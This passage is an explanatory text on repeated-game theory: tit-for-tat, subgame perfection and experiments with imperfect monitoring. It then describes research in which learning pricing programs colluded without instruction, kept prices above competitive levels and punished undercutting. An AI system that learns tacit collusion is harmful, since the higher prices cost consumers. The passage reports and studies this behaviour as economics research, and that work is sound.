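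Tit-for-tat is informative because it can be a Nash equilibrium without being subgame perfect. When mutual cooperation gives 48 points and the continuation probability is ¾, a player who punishes a lone defection by another tit-for-tat player averages 33.7 points, while one who forgives it averages 48. People who choose tit-for-tat are apparently willing to carry out a threat that subgame perfection rules out.

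This is weaker evidence against subgame perfection than it looks. A student doesn't know that her opponent is using tit-for-tat. After a defection, she may reasonably suspect that she has met someone who always defects, in which case defecting is her best reply. The results also don't fit the Nash condition exactly, since a player who always defects and one who uses tit-for-tat are not in equilibrium with each other when δ is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

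Players also depart from theory in experiments with noisy monitoring. Heller cites one by Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama in which the players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma saw private, imperfect signals. They retaliated more severely when the signals were more accurate, contrary to the theory of belief-free equilibria.

### Pricing algorithms

Computer programs allow a more direct test, because researchers can restart them after any history and see what they do. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and three co-authors let simple learning programs set prices for competing firms. Each program estimated how profitable each price would be after each combination of last period's prices, and revised its estimates by trial and error. The programs learned to charge more than the one-period equilibrium price without being told to collude.

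The researchers then forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to the high price. The programs had learned something like limited retaliation, even though nobody had designed a punishment. Along the path, they often, though not always, learned exact best replies to each other.

Such programs have less opportunity to learn off the path. With two firms and 15 possible prices, there are 225 combinations of last period's prices. A program revises its estimates for a combination only when that combination occurs, and it experiments less over time. Its estimates for the combinations that normally occur are therefore based on far more experience than its estimates for the rest, much as in the account of human learning above. Capitaine and colleagues say this literature is growing rapidly, and point to work from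 2026 that connects it with the folk theorem.
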